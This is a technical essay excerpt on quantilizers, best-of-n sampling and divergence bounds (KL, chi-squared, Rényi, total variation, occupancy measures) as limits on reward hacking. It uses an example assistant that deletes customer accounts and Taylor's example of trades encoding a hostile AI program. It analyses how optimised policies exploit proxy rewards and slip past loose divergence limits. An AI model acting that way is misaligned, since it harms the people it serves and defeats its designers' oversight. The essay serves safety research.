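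For language models, the formula is accurate when each individual response is improbable, so the draws seldom repeat. It can be badly wrong for questions with one obvious answer. When Beirami and colleagues asked a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for the capital of France, the formula already gave far too high a value at about 20 draws. Published comparisons that rely on it therefore tend to overstate how far best-of-n drifts.

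#### The same cap, but different KL

The table compares policies under continuous rewards. The average percentile is where the chosen action ranks by reward, on average, among the base policy's actions. It equals the probability that the chosen action has a higher reward than a fresh draw from the base policy.

| Policy | Largest density ratio | KL(π‖b), nats | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
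| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 100 | 4.6 | 99.5 |
| Best-of-100 | 100 | 3.6 | 99.0 |
| Best-of-271 | 271 | 4.6 | 99.6 |

Best-of-100 has a KL divergence one nat lower than the quantilizer's because it enforces the threshold less strictly. In 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of cases, none of its draws comes from the top 1%, and it returns something lower. The quantilizer scores higher at the same cap, as the second theorem implies. Best-of-n outscores it when the two have equal KL, but only by letting some actions become 271 times as likely. KL may matter more to someone who wants to preserve a model's general abilities, but a bound on hidden harms depends on the cap, so best-of-100 is no safer than the quantilizer in that respect, despite its smaller divergence.

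Designers can also sample from a quantilizer by drawing actions until one reaches the threshold, which takes 1/q draws on average. Beirami and colleagues, who call this method rewind-and-repeat, find that best-of-n gives a better trade-off between win rate and KL, while rewind-and-repeat raises the reward more for the same amount of computation. If the system stops at draw m, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(m − 1) equals the KL divergence on average, so a developer can estimate the drift by counting draws.

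In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) bring best-of-n closer to the exponential tilt by setting the number of draws to one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ. When the proxy reward is uniformly distributed under the base policy, the KL divergences of this "best-of-Poisson" policy and the tilted policy with the same expected reward differ by at most 0.007 nats. The best-of-Poisson policy's ratio cap is μ + 1, the average number of draws. Developers can therefore approximate a tilt without training, but a reward with any other distribution must first be converted to a percentile, and tilting by percentile differs from tilting by the raw score.

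#### Choosing n

A larger n can also increase the reward model's error on the selected responses. If its squared error averages ε² over the base policy's responses, then by the ratio cap it averages at most nε² over the responses that best-of-n selects, so the typical error may grow in proportion to √n. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n can do as well as any method when the policy it has to match has a bounded density ratio. Past a critical n, however, its true performance can fall. On grade-school mathematics problems, they found that accuracy first rose with n and then declined.

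Huang and colleagues propose a more complicated sampling method with a chi-squared penalty, which does not get worse as n grows. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reply that best-of-n with a tuned n mostly did better in those experiments, either giving better results or needing fewer samples. They also prove that it is optimal if we judge both the reward model and the final policy by pairwise comparisons instead of numerical rewards. They agree that too large an n still leads to reward hacking, so the practical difficulty is finding the right n without access to the true reward.

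### What the guarantee assumes

To turn the cost theorem into a guarantee about performance, we need Carey's assumption of k-adequate demonstrations, under which the hidden reward I averages at least −k over human actions. Suppose the proxy reward U never underestimates true performance, U + I, so I is never positive. Then −I is a non-negative cost that averages at most k, and a quantilizer's expected performance is at least

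E_π[U] − k/q.

Taylor proved that no policy has a better guarantee than the best quantilizer. A policy that takes even one action the demonstrators never take has no guarantee, because k-adequacy puts no limit on that action's hidden cost.

The formula also shows how to choose q. Lowering q raises both the average proxy reward and the possible hidden loss, and the guarantee is highest when it equals the threshold score M. For example, if U is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base policy and k is 0.005, the best choice is q = 0.1. The average proxy reward is then 0.95 and the possible hidden loss is 0.05, which gives a guarantee of 0.90, compared with 0.495 for imitation. At q = 0.01, the possible hidden loss rises to 0.5 and the guarantee falls to 0.495, no better than imitation.

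Small hidden benefits weaken the guarantee considerably. If I can be as high as c, these benefits can offset worse harms in the demonstrators' average, and the possible loss grows by (1 − q)c/q. In the example with q = 0.1, allowing hidden benefits of up to 0.01 lowers the guarantee from 0.90 to 0.81. Carey also analyses the case where the hidden reward has no upper limit.

| Hidden reward | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
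|---|---|---|
| At most c | Quantilizer | E_π[U] − k/q − (1 − q)c/q |
| At least −c, no upper limit | Pure optimisation or pure imitation, whichever guarantees more | max U − c, or E_b[U] − k |
| No limit in either direction | Pure imitation | E_b[U] − k |

When hidden harm cannot exceed c, an optimiser can lose at most c, so it may as well take the action with the highest proxy reward. A quantilizer could also lose c on every action it keeps, because large hidden benefits among the actions it drops could bring the demonstrators' average back up to −k. Its worst-case loss would then equal the optimiser's, and its proxy reward would be lower. If neither hidden harm nor hidden benefit is limited, any departure from the base policy is risky, because a huge benefit on an action the policy now takes less often can offset, in the demonstrators' average, a huge harm on one it takes more often.

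Carey also concludes that, when actions vary continuously, there is no worst-case guarantee for a system that adds a bonus for human-like behaviour to the proxy reward and then chooses the single action with the highest total. This is because every individual action has a base probability of zero. The argument does not apply to a KL penalty on the whole policy, because the resulting policy spreads probability over many actions.

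### Carey's three experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments with deliberately faulty proxy rewards. People played the games to provide demonstrations. Carey ranked the recorded games by proxy reward and trained neural networks to imitate the top fraction q, for q of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. Carey compared these networks with one that imitated all the games and with a reinforcement-learning agent that maximised the proxy.

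| Environment | Recorded games | Proxy reward | What the optimiser did | Quantilizers against imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Clearly better at q = 0.01 only |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between bumpers to score indefinitely | Somewhat worse |

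In all three environments the optimiser earned a high proxy reward but performed badly, and the quantilizers outperformed it. This is encouraging because the theory gives quantilizers no guarantee in Mountain Car or Hopper, where the hidden reward is unbounded. The comparison with imitation is less favourable, since quantilizers are useful only if they improve on the people they copy, and only one of the four settings, in one of the three environments, clearly did. Hopper suited the method because leaning forward was associated with better performance in the human games.

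Video Pinball should have been the best case because its hidden reward, a penalty for time spent using the bumper trick, is never positive. Yet even the proxy reward did not clearly rise as q fell. The networks evidently failed to reproduce the higher-scoring games they trained on, perhaps because the best 1% of 380 games is only about four games. Carey notes that the theorems assume exact access to the base distribution and exact sampling from its best fraction, and the experiments had neither. The experiments are better evidence about imitation learning from few examples than about the theorems.

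### Objections

#### Ordinary actions with large distant effects

MIRI reports Taylor's own finding that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Suppose one in every hundred replies to a complaint eventually leads to a hidden benefit worth 1,000, and another one in a hundred leads to a harm of the same size. The two cancel, so the staff appear harmless on average. But the harms alone average 10 per reply, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that average to 1,000 by choosing only the harmful replies, while still satisfying the cost theorem.

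This can happen only if the ranking is related to the distant effects. If the proxy reward is statistically independent of them, the top 1% contains benefits and harms in the usual proportions, and they still cancel. Most distant effects of answering a complaint are probably independent of the proxy reward. The objection is stronger for a very capable system that can foresee distant effects, if its proxy reward happens to favour the harmful ones.

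Taylor also proposed "targeted impact" quantilization, which requires low impact only in some restricted domain. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post that works through Taylor's paper, could not find how the resulting algorithm differs from an ordinary quantilizer. One commenter points out that the guarantee needs a bound on hidden costs, and the post's author doubts that useful bounds exist. Such a bound seems more plausible for a narrow task with few lasting effects than for running a company.

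#### An optimiser with a limited number of bits

A quantilizer over random behaviour is hardly different from an optimiser. If the base policy picks strategies by running random computer programs, a strategy that takes m bits to specify has a probability of roughly 2⁻ᵐ, so a quantilizer with q at or just below that level does at least as well as the best m-bit strategy. Conversely, about m bits are enough to specify a strategy in the top 2⁻ᵐ, by giving the position of the first such strategy in a long pseudo-random list. Up to a constant number of bits, then, the quantilizer performs like a perfect optimiser whose output must fit in log₂(1/q) bits. Almost all random strategies are useless, so q has to be tiny before the system achieves anything, and limiting each strategy to at most 1/q times its base probability then rules out very little.

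The equivalence is much less worrying when the base policy is human. Suppose people steer a robot by remote control and make coffee half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 that ranks attempts by success will succeed every time, with only log₂ 4 = 2 bits of selection. An optimiser that can only choose among four samples of human behaviour has little scope for an elaborate plan. The choice of base policy therefore matters more than the choice of q, and designers cannot replace missing human data with a broad distribution over possible actions and expect the same protection.

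#### The cost of sampling and the loss of ability

Sampling from a quantilizer takes about 1/q draws and provides log₂(1/q) bits of selection. A hundred draws give 6.6 bits, and a million give only 20. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that developers would probably gain more by training a larger model for longer. They could avoid repeating the draws for every output by training a second model on the selected outputs, as Meta did when it fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-n samples. But the second model only approximates the policy it copies, so its ratio cap is no longer guaranteed.

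Some tasks are beyond a quantilizer at any practical q. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a system that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way people do. Its imitation of a human player almost never fills in the grid correctly, so a quantilizer based on that imitation almost never does either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, rejects quantilizers on similar grounds. It argues that they restrict planning and execution in general, and that the safety gained is unlikely to justify the lost performance.

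*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable than its base policy. A commenter replies that the right comparison is with an optimiser, and that quantilizers are meant for tasks where the base policy is safe and needs only light filtering. The arithmetic supports this narrower use. If people succeed at a task once in ten attempts, and the proxy reward ranks successes above failures, q = 0.1 makes success certain and multiplies any hidden expected harm by at most ten. If they succeed once in a million attempts, the same reliability requires q of one in a million, and the hidden expected harm may rise a millionfold. Even the tenfold limit applies only to a single choice, because the factors can multiply when a system quantilizes repeatedly. It is also a limit relative to people only if the base policy has learned their probabilities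 correctly.

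## How likely a rare action can become under each kind of bound

The complaints assistant's base policy deletes the customer's account in one case in a million. A policy that keeps only the best 1% of the base policy's behaviour has a largest density ratio of 100, a chi-squared divergence of 99 and a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. A designer who wants to allow this much optimisation could set the limit at any one of these figures. Each limit is just loose enough to allow the best-1% policy, but the highest rate at which other policies could delete accounts differs greatly between the limits.

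| Measure | Limit | Highest possible probability of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap (Rényi, order ∞) | 100 | 0.01% |
| Rényi, order 4 | 4.6 nats | 0.1% |
| Chi-squared (Rényi, order 2) | 99 (4.6 nats) | 1% |
| Rényi, order 1.5 | 4.6 nats | 4% |
| KL (Rényi, order 1) | 4.6 nats | 38% |
| Total variation | 0.99 | 99% |

If each deletion does a million units of hidden harm, the base policy's expected harm from deletions is 1 unit. A ratio cap of 100 limits this to 100 units, the chi-squared limit to about 10,000, and the KL budget to about 380,000.

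### Deriving the limits

Let A be any set of actions, and write b(A) and π(A) for its total probability under b and π. A ratio cap of 100 applies to every action in A, so summing their probabilities gives π(A) ≤ 100 b(A). *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses the same step to limit how often a model reproduces a copyrighted text. It compares the model with one trained without that text, which should almost never produce a copy by accident.

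For chi-squared, divide and multiply each probability by √b(a) and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

π(A) = Σ [π(a)/√b(a)] √b(a) ≤ √[(1 + χ²) b(A)],

where the sum runs over the actions in A. With χ² = 99 and b(A) = 10⁻⁶, the right-hand side is √(100 × 10⁻⁶), or 1%. The deletion can therefore become 10,000 times as likely, and the permitted factor grows as 1/√b(A) for rarer actions. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, find the same growth in a standard bound on how small changes to a model affect a rare event, and reject that bound as too loose to be useful.

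Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, gives a limit for every Rényi order α above 1:

π(A) ≤ [exp(D_α(π‖b)) b(A)]^((α−1)/α).

*Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) uses this inequality to limit how much one person's data can raise the probability of a bad outcome. Setting α = 2 gives the chi-squared result. As α grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the inequality becomes the ratio cap. As α falls towards 1, the exponent approaches 0 and the right-hand side approaches 1, so KL needs a different argument.

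Write p for b(A) and x for π(A). The KL divergence splits into a part that depends only on these two numbers and a part that depends on how each policy distributes probability inside and outside A:

KL(π‖b) = x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln[(1 − x)/(1 − p)] + x KL_A + (1 − x) KL_rest.

KL_A is the divergence between the two policies given that the action is in A, and KL_rest is the divergence given that it is not. Neither can be negative, so

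KL(π‖b) ≥ x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln[(1 − x)/(1 − p)].

This is the two-outcome case of the data-processing inequality, which van Erven and Harremoës prove for every Rényi order. Under this inequality, discarding information about an outcome, here by recording only whether the assistant deleted the account, cannot increase the divergence. Setting p = 10⁻⁶ and the left-hand side to ln 100 gives x ≈ 0.38. A policy can reach this limit exactly by deleting the account in 38% of cases and otherwise acting as the base policy does.

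The equation has no simple solution for x, but a slightly looser bound does:

x ≤ [KL(π‖b) + ln 2] / ln(1/p).

For the deletion, this is 5.3/13.8, or 38.4%.

### Why KL allows so much

The policy that deletes 38% of accounts has made deletion about 380,000 times as likely, which a ratio cap of 100 forbids. The KL divergence multiplies the logarithm of that factor, about 12.9 nats, by the 38% probability of deletion, giving 4.9 nats. The other actions have become less likely, which subtracts 0.3 nats and brings the total to 4.6.

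Because KL is an average, a policy can use nearly all of its budget on one action. Making the deletion certain requires ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. If the deletion were a thousand times rarer under the base policy, this would require only 6.9 nats more. The table gives the highest probability an action can reach under each of three budgets.

| Base probability | 1 nat | 5 nats | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
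| 10⁻³ | 22% | 80% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9.5% | 41% | 76% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 5.9% | 27% | 52% |

With a KL limit of 10 nats, an action that the base policy takes once in a billion cases can become more likely than not. Capping the probability ratio at e¹⁰, or about 22,000, would limit that action's probability to about 0.002%.

Cohen and colleagues write in their introduction that a KL limit keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base policy. This holds only when the budget is small compared with ln(1/p), where p is the outcome's probability under the base policy. The budget would have to be about 0.0004 nats, less than a ten-thousandth of the original 4.6, to keep the probability of the deletion below one in 10,000, as the ratio cap does. Cohen and colleagues allow 10 or 20 nats for a whole episode in their experiments. Any behaviour that occurs in one base-policy episode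 in a million could reach a probability of 76% with 10 nats and become certain with 20.

Measuring the KL divergence after training would not reliably reveal that a rare action has become much more common. A policy that deletes accounts in 0.1% of cases, a thousand times as often as the base policy, can have a divergence of only 0.006 nats. A developer would have to check for deletions directly, because such a small divergence would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary effects of training.

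#### Conditions that rule out the worst case

Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, explain the difference using the log density ratio, ln[π(a)/b(a)]. The KL divergence fixes only this log ratio's mean under π, but bounding a rare event's probability also requires control over the log ratio's higher moments, which Rényi divergences of order above 1 provide. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) used these divergences earlier to bound rare-event probabilities when the true model is uncertain.

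Birrell and colleagues also find that KL often gives the tighter bound for common events, so they recommend computing both bounds and using the smaller. Suppose a policy has a KL budget of half a nat and a ratio cap of e, about 2.7. An action with a base probability of 50% can rise to 100% under the cap but only to 95% under the KL budget. An action with a base probability of 0.1% can rise to 0.27% under the cap and to 13% under the KL budget.

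Vyas and colleagues show what a KL budget needs in order to protect against rare events. Suppose the log density ratio stays within a fraction ε of its mean, except with probability δ under π. Then, in nats,

π(A) ≤ exp[(1 + ε) KL(π‖b)] b(A) + δ.

A policy that keeps the best 1% has a log ratio of ln 100 for every action it takes, so ε and δ are both zero and the bound matches the ratio cap. For the policy that deletes 38% of accounts, the log ratio is 12.9 for deletions and −0.5 for everything else. Excluding the deletions requires a δ of at least 0.38, and including them requires a large enough ε, so the bound is at least 38% either way.

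Work on distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher, uses a weaker condition. For some results, *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) assumes that the student's probability of any sequence of actions is at most a fixed multiple of the teacher's. For others, it needs only a limit on how unevenly the KL divergence accumulates across sequences. That limit would rule out some policies that concentrate their drift on a few customers, such as one that always deletes the accounts of one customer in three and treats the rest as the base policy would. This policy has an average divergence of exactly ln 100. But the limit does not control how a policy distributes its divergence among the actions available in a single situation, so an assistant that makes only one decision could still delete 38% of accounts.

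A designer who records only the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling can miss a much tighter limit on rare actions. Best-of-100 has a ratio cap of 100, so it cannot delete more than 0.01% of accounts. By Mroueh's bounds, its KL divergence is at most 3.6 nats, its chi-squared divergence at most 49 and its total variation at most 0.945. Taken alone, the KL bound would allow a deletion rate of 31%, the chi-squared bound 0.7% and the total variation bound 94.5%.

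### When a tilted policy does better

The worst case under a KL budget allows a policy of any form, but the exact tilted policy can raise an action's probability by a factor of at most exp(R/β), where R is the range of the reward. In the earlier example with β = 0.2, tilting used 2.1 nats and raised the deletion's probability to only 60 in a million. An arbitrary policy with the same KL divergence could delete 19% of accounts.

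How much the cap helps depends on β. Suppose deletion is a one-in-a-million action that earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The tilted policy deletes 0.015% of accounts at β = 0.2, 2.2% at β = 0.1 and 99.8% at β = 0.05. The protection largely disappears once R/β reaches ln(1/p), which is 13.8 in this example.

The policy that deletes 38% of accounts is a tilted policy for this reward, with β ≈ 0.075. A designer who sets a KL budget of 4.6 nats and lets it determine β therefore can't guarantee a deletion rate below 38%, even if training finds the exact optimum. To get a known cap on the ratio, the designer has to fix both β and the reward's range.

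Ordinary actions can also limit how likely the deletion becomes if they score at least as well. If all the actions that score at least as well as the deletion have a total base probability of s, they contribute at least s exp(r/β) to the normalising constant Z, where r is the deletion's reward. The tilt can therefore multiply the deletion's probability by at most 1/s. This holds for every β and even for unbounded rewards, provided Z is finite. For example, if refunds and vouchers together make up 12% of the base policy's behaviour and score at least as well as deletion, the tilt makes deletion at most 8.3 times as likely. An exact tilt can make an action much more likely only if the action outscores almost everything the base policy normally does, as deletion might if it reliably prevents bad ratings.

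*SAGE* (2026) derives a related bound while studying how language models learn from rewards given only at the end of a long chain of reasoning. If the reward is never negative and the base policy earns any reward at all with probability p, the total variation between the tilted and base policies is at most

[exp(R/β) − 1] p.

At R = 1, β = 0.2 and p = 10⁻⁶, the limit is about 0.00015. *SAGE* treats this as an obstacle to learning, because training can hardly move the model towards solutions it almost never produces. The same limit applies whether the rare action is writing a correct proof or deleting an account, so a penalty strong enough to keep rare harms rare will do the same to rare successes.

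These protections fail when training doesn't reach the exact optimum. As calculated earlier, a policy 0.1 nats from the tilted policy can give a one-in-a-million action a probability of about 1.2%. The bound exp(R/β) also fails when the reward model's scores are unbounded, whereas an exact quantilizer keeps its ratio cap whatever the scores are.

### Total variation offers the least protection

Under a total variation limit of 0.1, the assistant can move ten percentage points of probability from investigation to deletion, which makes deletion about 100,000 times as likely.

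Cohen and colleagues prove that if the optimal policy under a limit on total variation from the base policy gives any action more probability than the base policy does, that action must have the highest expected reward available. If the policy had instead raised the probability of a suboptimal action, moving a small amount of probability, ε, from that action to an optimal one would increase the expected reward. This would reduce the first action's difference from the base policy by ε and increase the other's by at most ε, so the total variation would not rise. The policy therefore could not have been optimal.

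The theorem holds even if the base policy imitates people perfectly. If the proxy reward favours deletion, the optimiser moves as much probability as it can to deletion and none to other actions, even those that score only slightly lower, such as vouchers. A tilted policy would also make vouchers more common if they scored well enough, and if their score were close to deletion's, it would multiply both probabilities by nearly the same factor.

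This weakness also makes it unwise to convert a KL budget into a total variation limit. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by √(KL/2), so a budget of 0.02 nats limits total variation to 0.1, which would let the probability of the deletion rise to 10%. Applying the two-outcome inequality directly to the same budget limits that probability to 0.3%.

### Actions with zero base probability

A policy π with a finite budget on KL(π‖b) can never take an action that the base policy b never takes, because the term π(a) ln[π(a)/b(a)] is infinite when b(a) is zero and π(a) is positive. Cohen and colleagues prefer KL to total variation for this reason. A budget of 4.6 nats on KL in the other direction, KL(b‖π), would let π give such an action 99% probability.

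An extremely small base probability gives much less protection than a base probability of zero. Under the usual budget of 4.6 nats for KL(π‖b), the base probability of deletion would have to be about 10⁻²⁰⁰ to keep the optimised policy's probability of deletion below 1%, and about 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ to keep it below one in 10,000. A KL budget can therefore guarantee that the optimised policy never takes an action only if the base policy gives that action a probability of exactly zero, which models learned from data rarely do.

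## Divergence over long sequences of actions

A complaints assistant makes a series of decisions, and even a single answer from a language model involves hundreds, one per token. Small permitted changes at each step can add up to a large change over an answer or a day's work. How fast they add up, and how much must be given up to prevent this, depend on how divergence is measured.

### Adding divergences and multiplying caps

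Suppose an episode consists of T actions with observations in between, such as the customer's replies. The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so its probabilities cancel in the density ratio of the whole episode:

π(episode)/b(episode) = Π π(a_t | H_t)/b(a_t | H_t),

where H_t is everything that happened before step t. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging under π gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

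KL of the episode = E_π [ Σ KL of step t, given H_t ].

Cohen and colleagues apply this to an agent whose whole lifetime is one long episode. They also take the largest value over all possible observations, so their limit holds whatever the environment does.

The average is over the situations that π actually reaches, so even a drastic change in a rare situation can add little to it.

If each action can become at most 1/q times as likely at any step, these caps multiply across steps, so an episode of T steps can become up to (1/q)^T times as likely. The table shows how quickly this limit grows with T.

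| Limit at each step | One 500-token answer | A thousand such answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap of 2 per token | 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ | about 10¹⁵⁰⁵¹⁵ |
| Ratio cap of 1.01 per token | 145 | about 10²¹⁶¹ |
| Ratio cap of 100 per answer | 100 | 10²⁰⁰⁰ |
| KL of 0.01 nats per token | 5 nats | 5,000 nats |

To keep the thousand answers within a factor of 100 overall, the cap on each token would have to be about 1.00001. A per-answer KL budget resets with every prompt, so it does not limit the total over a thousand prompts either.

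A designer could instead set a single limit of 20 nats for all thousand answers combined. The policy could then concentrate its divergence in one answer, following the base policy in 999 cases and deleting one particular customer's account with certainty, which uses 13.8 nats. It could also spread the divergence evenly, using 0.02 nats on every answer and deleting about 0.3% of accounts. A limit of 0.02 nats on each answer would also keep the total within 20 nats, but it would rule out the first of these policies.

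### Harm that depends on a combination of actions

The multiplied caps matter only if the harm depends on how actions combine. Suppose instead that the total harm is the sum of the harms from each action, and that actions don't affect later situations. With a cap of 1/q at every step, the expected harm from each action is at most 1/q times its level under the base policy, so the expected total is too. For example, the base policy deletes 0.001 accounts on average in a thousand complaints, so a cap of 100 on each reply allows an average of at most 0.1, however many replies there are.

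Vouchers are different if the company can afford only 100 a day. The base policy offers one in 2% of cases, or about 20 per thousand complaints. If the complaints are independent, the chance that it offers 100 or more is below 10⁻³⁶. The earlier quantilizer with q = 0.05 offers vouchers in 40% of cases, so it will almost certainly issue several hundred, even though no single reply breaks the 20-fold cap.

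Jessica Taylor used a pair of games to show the same effect exactly. In each game the player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number, and the base policy picks uniformly. A system that selects the top eighth in each game separately names two numbers above 0.875. The base policy does this in 1/64 of cases, so if all the cost comes from such pairs, the expected cost rises 64-fold. A system that selects the top eighth of pairs, ranked by total score, picks uniformly among pairs that add up to at least 1.5, so the expected cost from the same pairs rises only eightfold.

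The safer system also scores lower, with an average total of 1.67 against 1.88, but it is the best available under an overall cap of 8. To meet that cap by selecting separately in each game, the designer would have to accept the top 35% each time, for an average total of 1.65.

Taylor's second example is a trading system that buys or sells one share of Google every minute. The base policy does each half the time, so no trade can become more than twice as likely. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the file as a program. A system could time its sales so that the file contains the source code of a hostile AI. Each trade would be ordinary, so a designer who assumes that the total cost is the sum of the costs of individual trades would conclude that the system is at most twice as costly as the base policy. The base policy would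 produce that exact sequence with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so a policy that always produces it has a KL divergence of about 693,000 nats from the base policy.

Taylor does not think selecting each trade separately would lead to this, and considers separate selection usually safe. The example is an objection to the assumption that costs are additive, because that assumption permits both the hostile program and harmless trading. Taylor leaves open whether any condition would exclude the program but still allow separate selection.

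### The price of limiting whole episodes

A cap on the whole episode covers every such pattern, including those nobody has thought of, but it leaves much less room for improvement. In a thousand rounds of Taylor's number game, the base policy scores 500 on average, and selecting the top eighth in each round scores 937.5. Selecting the top eighth of complete episodes scores only about 515, because the base policy's total has a standard deviation of about 9 and the best eighth of episodes average 1.65 standard deviations above the mean.

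A policy with a KL budget of ln 8, or 2.1 nats, for all thousand rounds does little better. By the earlier square-root bound, it can gain at most 18.6 points in total. The variance of the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, so for a fixed budget the possible gain grows with √T and the gain per round shrinks. To gain even 0.1 per round, the policy needs at least 60 nats over the thousand rounds. With 60 nats, a policy could always produce an outcome that the base policy produces once in 10²⁶ episodes.

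Reliable success requires less divergence from the base policy when that policy already completes the whole task fairly often. If the base policy succeeds in one episode in a hundred, a whole-episode cap of 100 allows certain success, however many steps the task has. If it gets each of 100 necessary steps right 90% of the time, it completes the task once in about 38,000 attempts. Certain success then requires a whole-episode cap of about 38,000, or 10.5 nats, although a cap of 1.11 on each step would be enough.

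The same numbers determine the amount of computation. Each of a quantilizer's 1/q draws is now a complete episode, so the system has to generate about 38,000 episodes for every one it uses. Choosing step by step takes about 111 draws in total, if the proxy reward can identify the right action at each step. The system also has to simulate the customer's replies, because it can't serve a real customer 38,000 times. Errors in the simulation can affect which episode it chooses.

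### Comparing actions and comparing occupancy

A small bias in the same direction at every step can take an agent somewhere its demonstrators never went. For example, suppose the base policy nudges a vehicle left or right with equal probability, while π nudges it left 55% of the time. At each step, the largest density ratio is 1.1 and the KL divergence is 0.005 nats. After 10,000 steps, π has moved the vehicle about 1,000 nudges to the left, whereas the base policy typically leaves it 100 nudges from the centre.

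*Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example in which a policy controls a simulated patient's insulin. The proxy reward includes the cost of insulin, so the policy tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy does. The doses look similar, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. In such states, a base policy learned from human data may act strangely, so staying close to it no longer helps.

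Laidlaw and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways to compare policies. One compares their action distributions, which are the probabilities each policy gives to the next action, in each state that π visits. The other compares their occupancy measures, which are the share of time each policy spends in each state, or taking each action in each state. States further in the future usually count for less. Discounting by 1% per step is equivalent to assuming a 1% chance that the episode ends after each step.

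Suppose the assistant now manages one customer's account over a long exchange that has a 1% chance of ending after each message. At each message, the base policy permanently deletes the account with probability one in a million, and π does so with probability 1%.

| Comparison | Base policy | Optimised policy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of deletion at each message, while the account exists | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.01 |
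| Share of messages for which the account is already gone | 0.01% | 50% | 0.50 |

The average KL between the action distributions is only 0.04 nats per message, but a low average can be misleading. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any limit on such an average, however small, there is an environment in which a policy within the limit loses almost all the reward it could lose, while the best policy has to drift arbitrarily far. They compare this to a car on a cliff road, where a slightly higher chance of turning sharply towards the edge is disastrous. A penalty strict enough to prevent that would also prevent almost any improvement in the driving.

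This result is consistent with the chain rule. The average is the total divided by the length of the episode, so a long episode can have a small average and a large total. In the account example, the KL of the whole exchange is 4.1 nats, which is enough to detect that something has changed. A small limit on whole-episode KL would exclude this policy, but it would have the drawback already described.

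A policy's average reward is the sum, over states and actions, of the fraction of time it spends on each multiplied by the reward there. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, two policies' average rewards therefore differ by at most the total variation distance between their occupancy measures. This holds for every such reward function, including the true one that the designers failed to write down. In simulated tasks, penalising occupancy divergence gave better performance on the true reward than penalising action divergence.

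The bound is only as reliable as the assumed range of the reward and, as with single actions, a small total variation still allows rare but very harmful outcomes. The distinction between single actions and sequences matters for agents that hold long conversations or use tools, but not for a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, since its whole answer counts as a single action.

### Quantilising over states

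*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) extended quantilizers to long-running agents by having the agent choose at random among rewarding states. In its model, the agent sees the true reward, between 0 and 1, except in at most m "corrupt" states out of N. For instance, standing in the shower might short-circuit a household robot's reward sensor and give it the maximum score.

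Their simple version assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other and can stay wherever it likes. It also assumes that good states are common: for every threshold δ, at most a fraction δ of states have a true reward below δ. The agent wanders until it has visited every state. It then picks one uniformly from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. At least (1 − δ)N states qualify, and at most m of these are corrupt, so the average true reward is at least

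δ [1 − m/((1 − δ)N)].

The best choice is δ = 1 − √(m/N), which guarantees (1 − √(m/N))². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the guarantee is 0.94. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximises the observed reward can get almost no true reward, because it may stay in a corrupt state permanently.

Few real tasks let an agent collect reward by standing still, so the general version assumes only that the environment is ergodic, meaning that every fixed policy settles into a long-run pattern of visits that does not depend on where it started. Everitt and colleagues look for policies that draw their reward from separate sets of states, because a random choice among high-scoring policies would fail if they all collected their reward from the same corrupt state by different routes. Every state in a set of size n must contribute at least δ/n to its policy's average reward. The agent picks a state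 at random from all the sets together and follows the policy for that state's set. If the sets contain M states in total, the average true reward is at least δ(1 − m/M).

This guarantee can be weak, because an agent that spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states needs a δ close to zero. The method also has to evaluate every fixed policy, and a five-by-five grid with five moves has about 3 × 10¹⁷ deterministic policies alone. Everitt and colleagues intended the general version only as theory.

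The simple version of the quantilising agent was tested on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. With four good tiles worth 0.9 each, the agent averaged a true reward of about 0.77 at δ = 0.8, compared with 0.01 for a standard learning algorithm. With only one good tile, its average fell to 0.05, so the method depends heavily on good states outnumbering corrupt ones.

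Exponentially weighting actions by reward offered less protection, averaging 0.11 with four good tiles. If many actions lead to a corrupt state and only one leads to a good state, a policy that spreads its probability over actions will nearly always end up in the corrupt state. Sampling over states avoids this, but neither method starts from human behaviour. The agent also has to explore everything before it chooses, which is unacceptable if some states are irreversible disasters.

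### Quantilal policies

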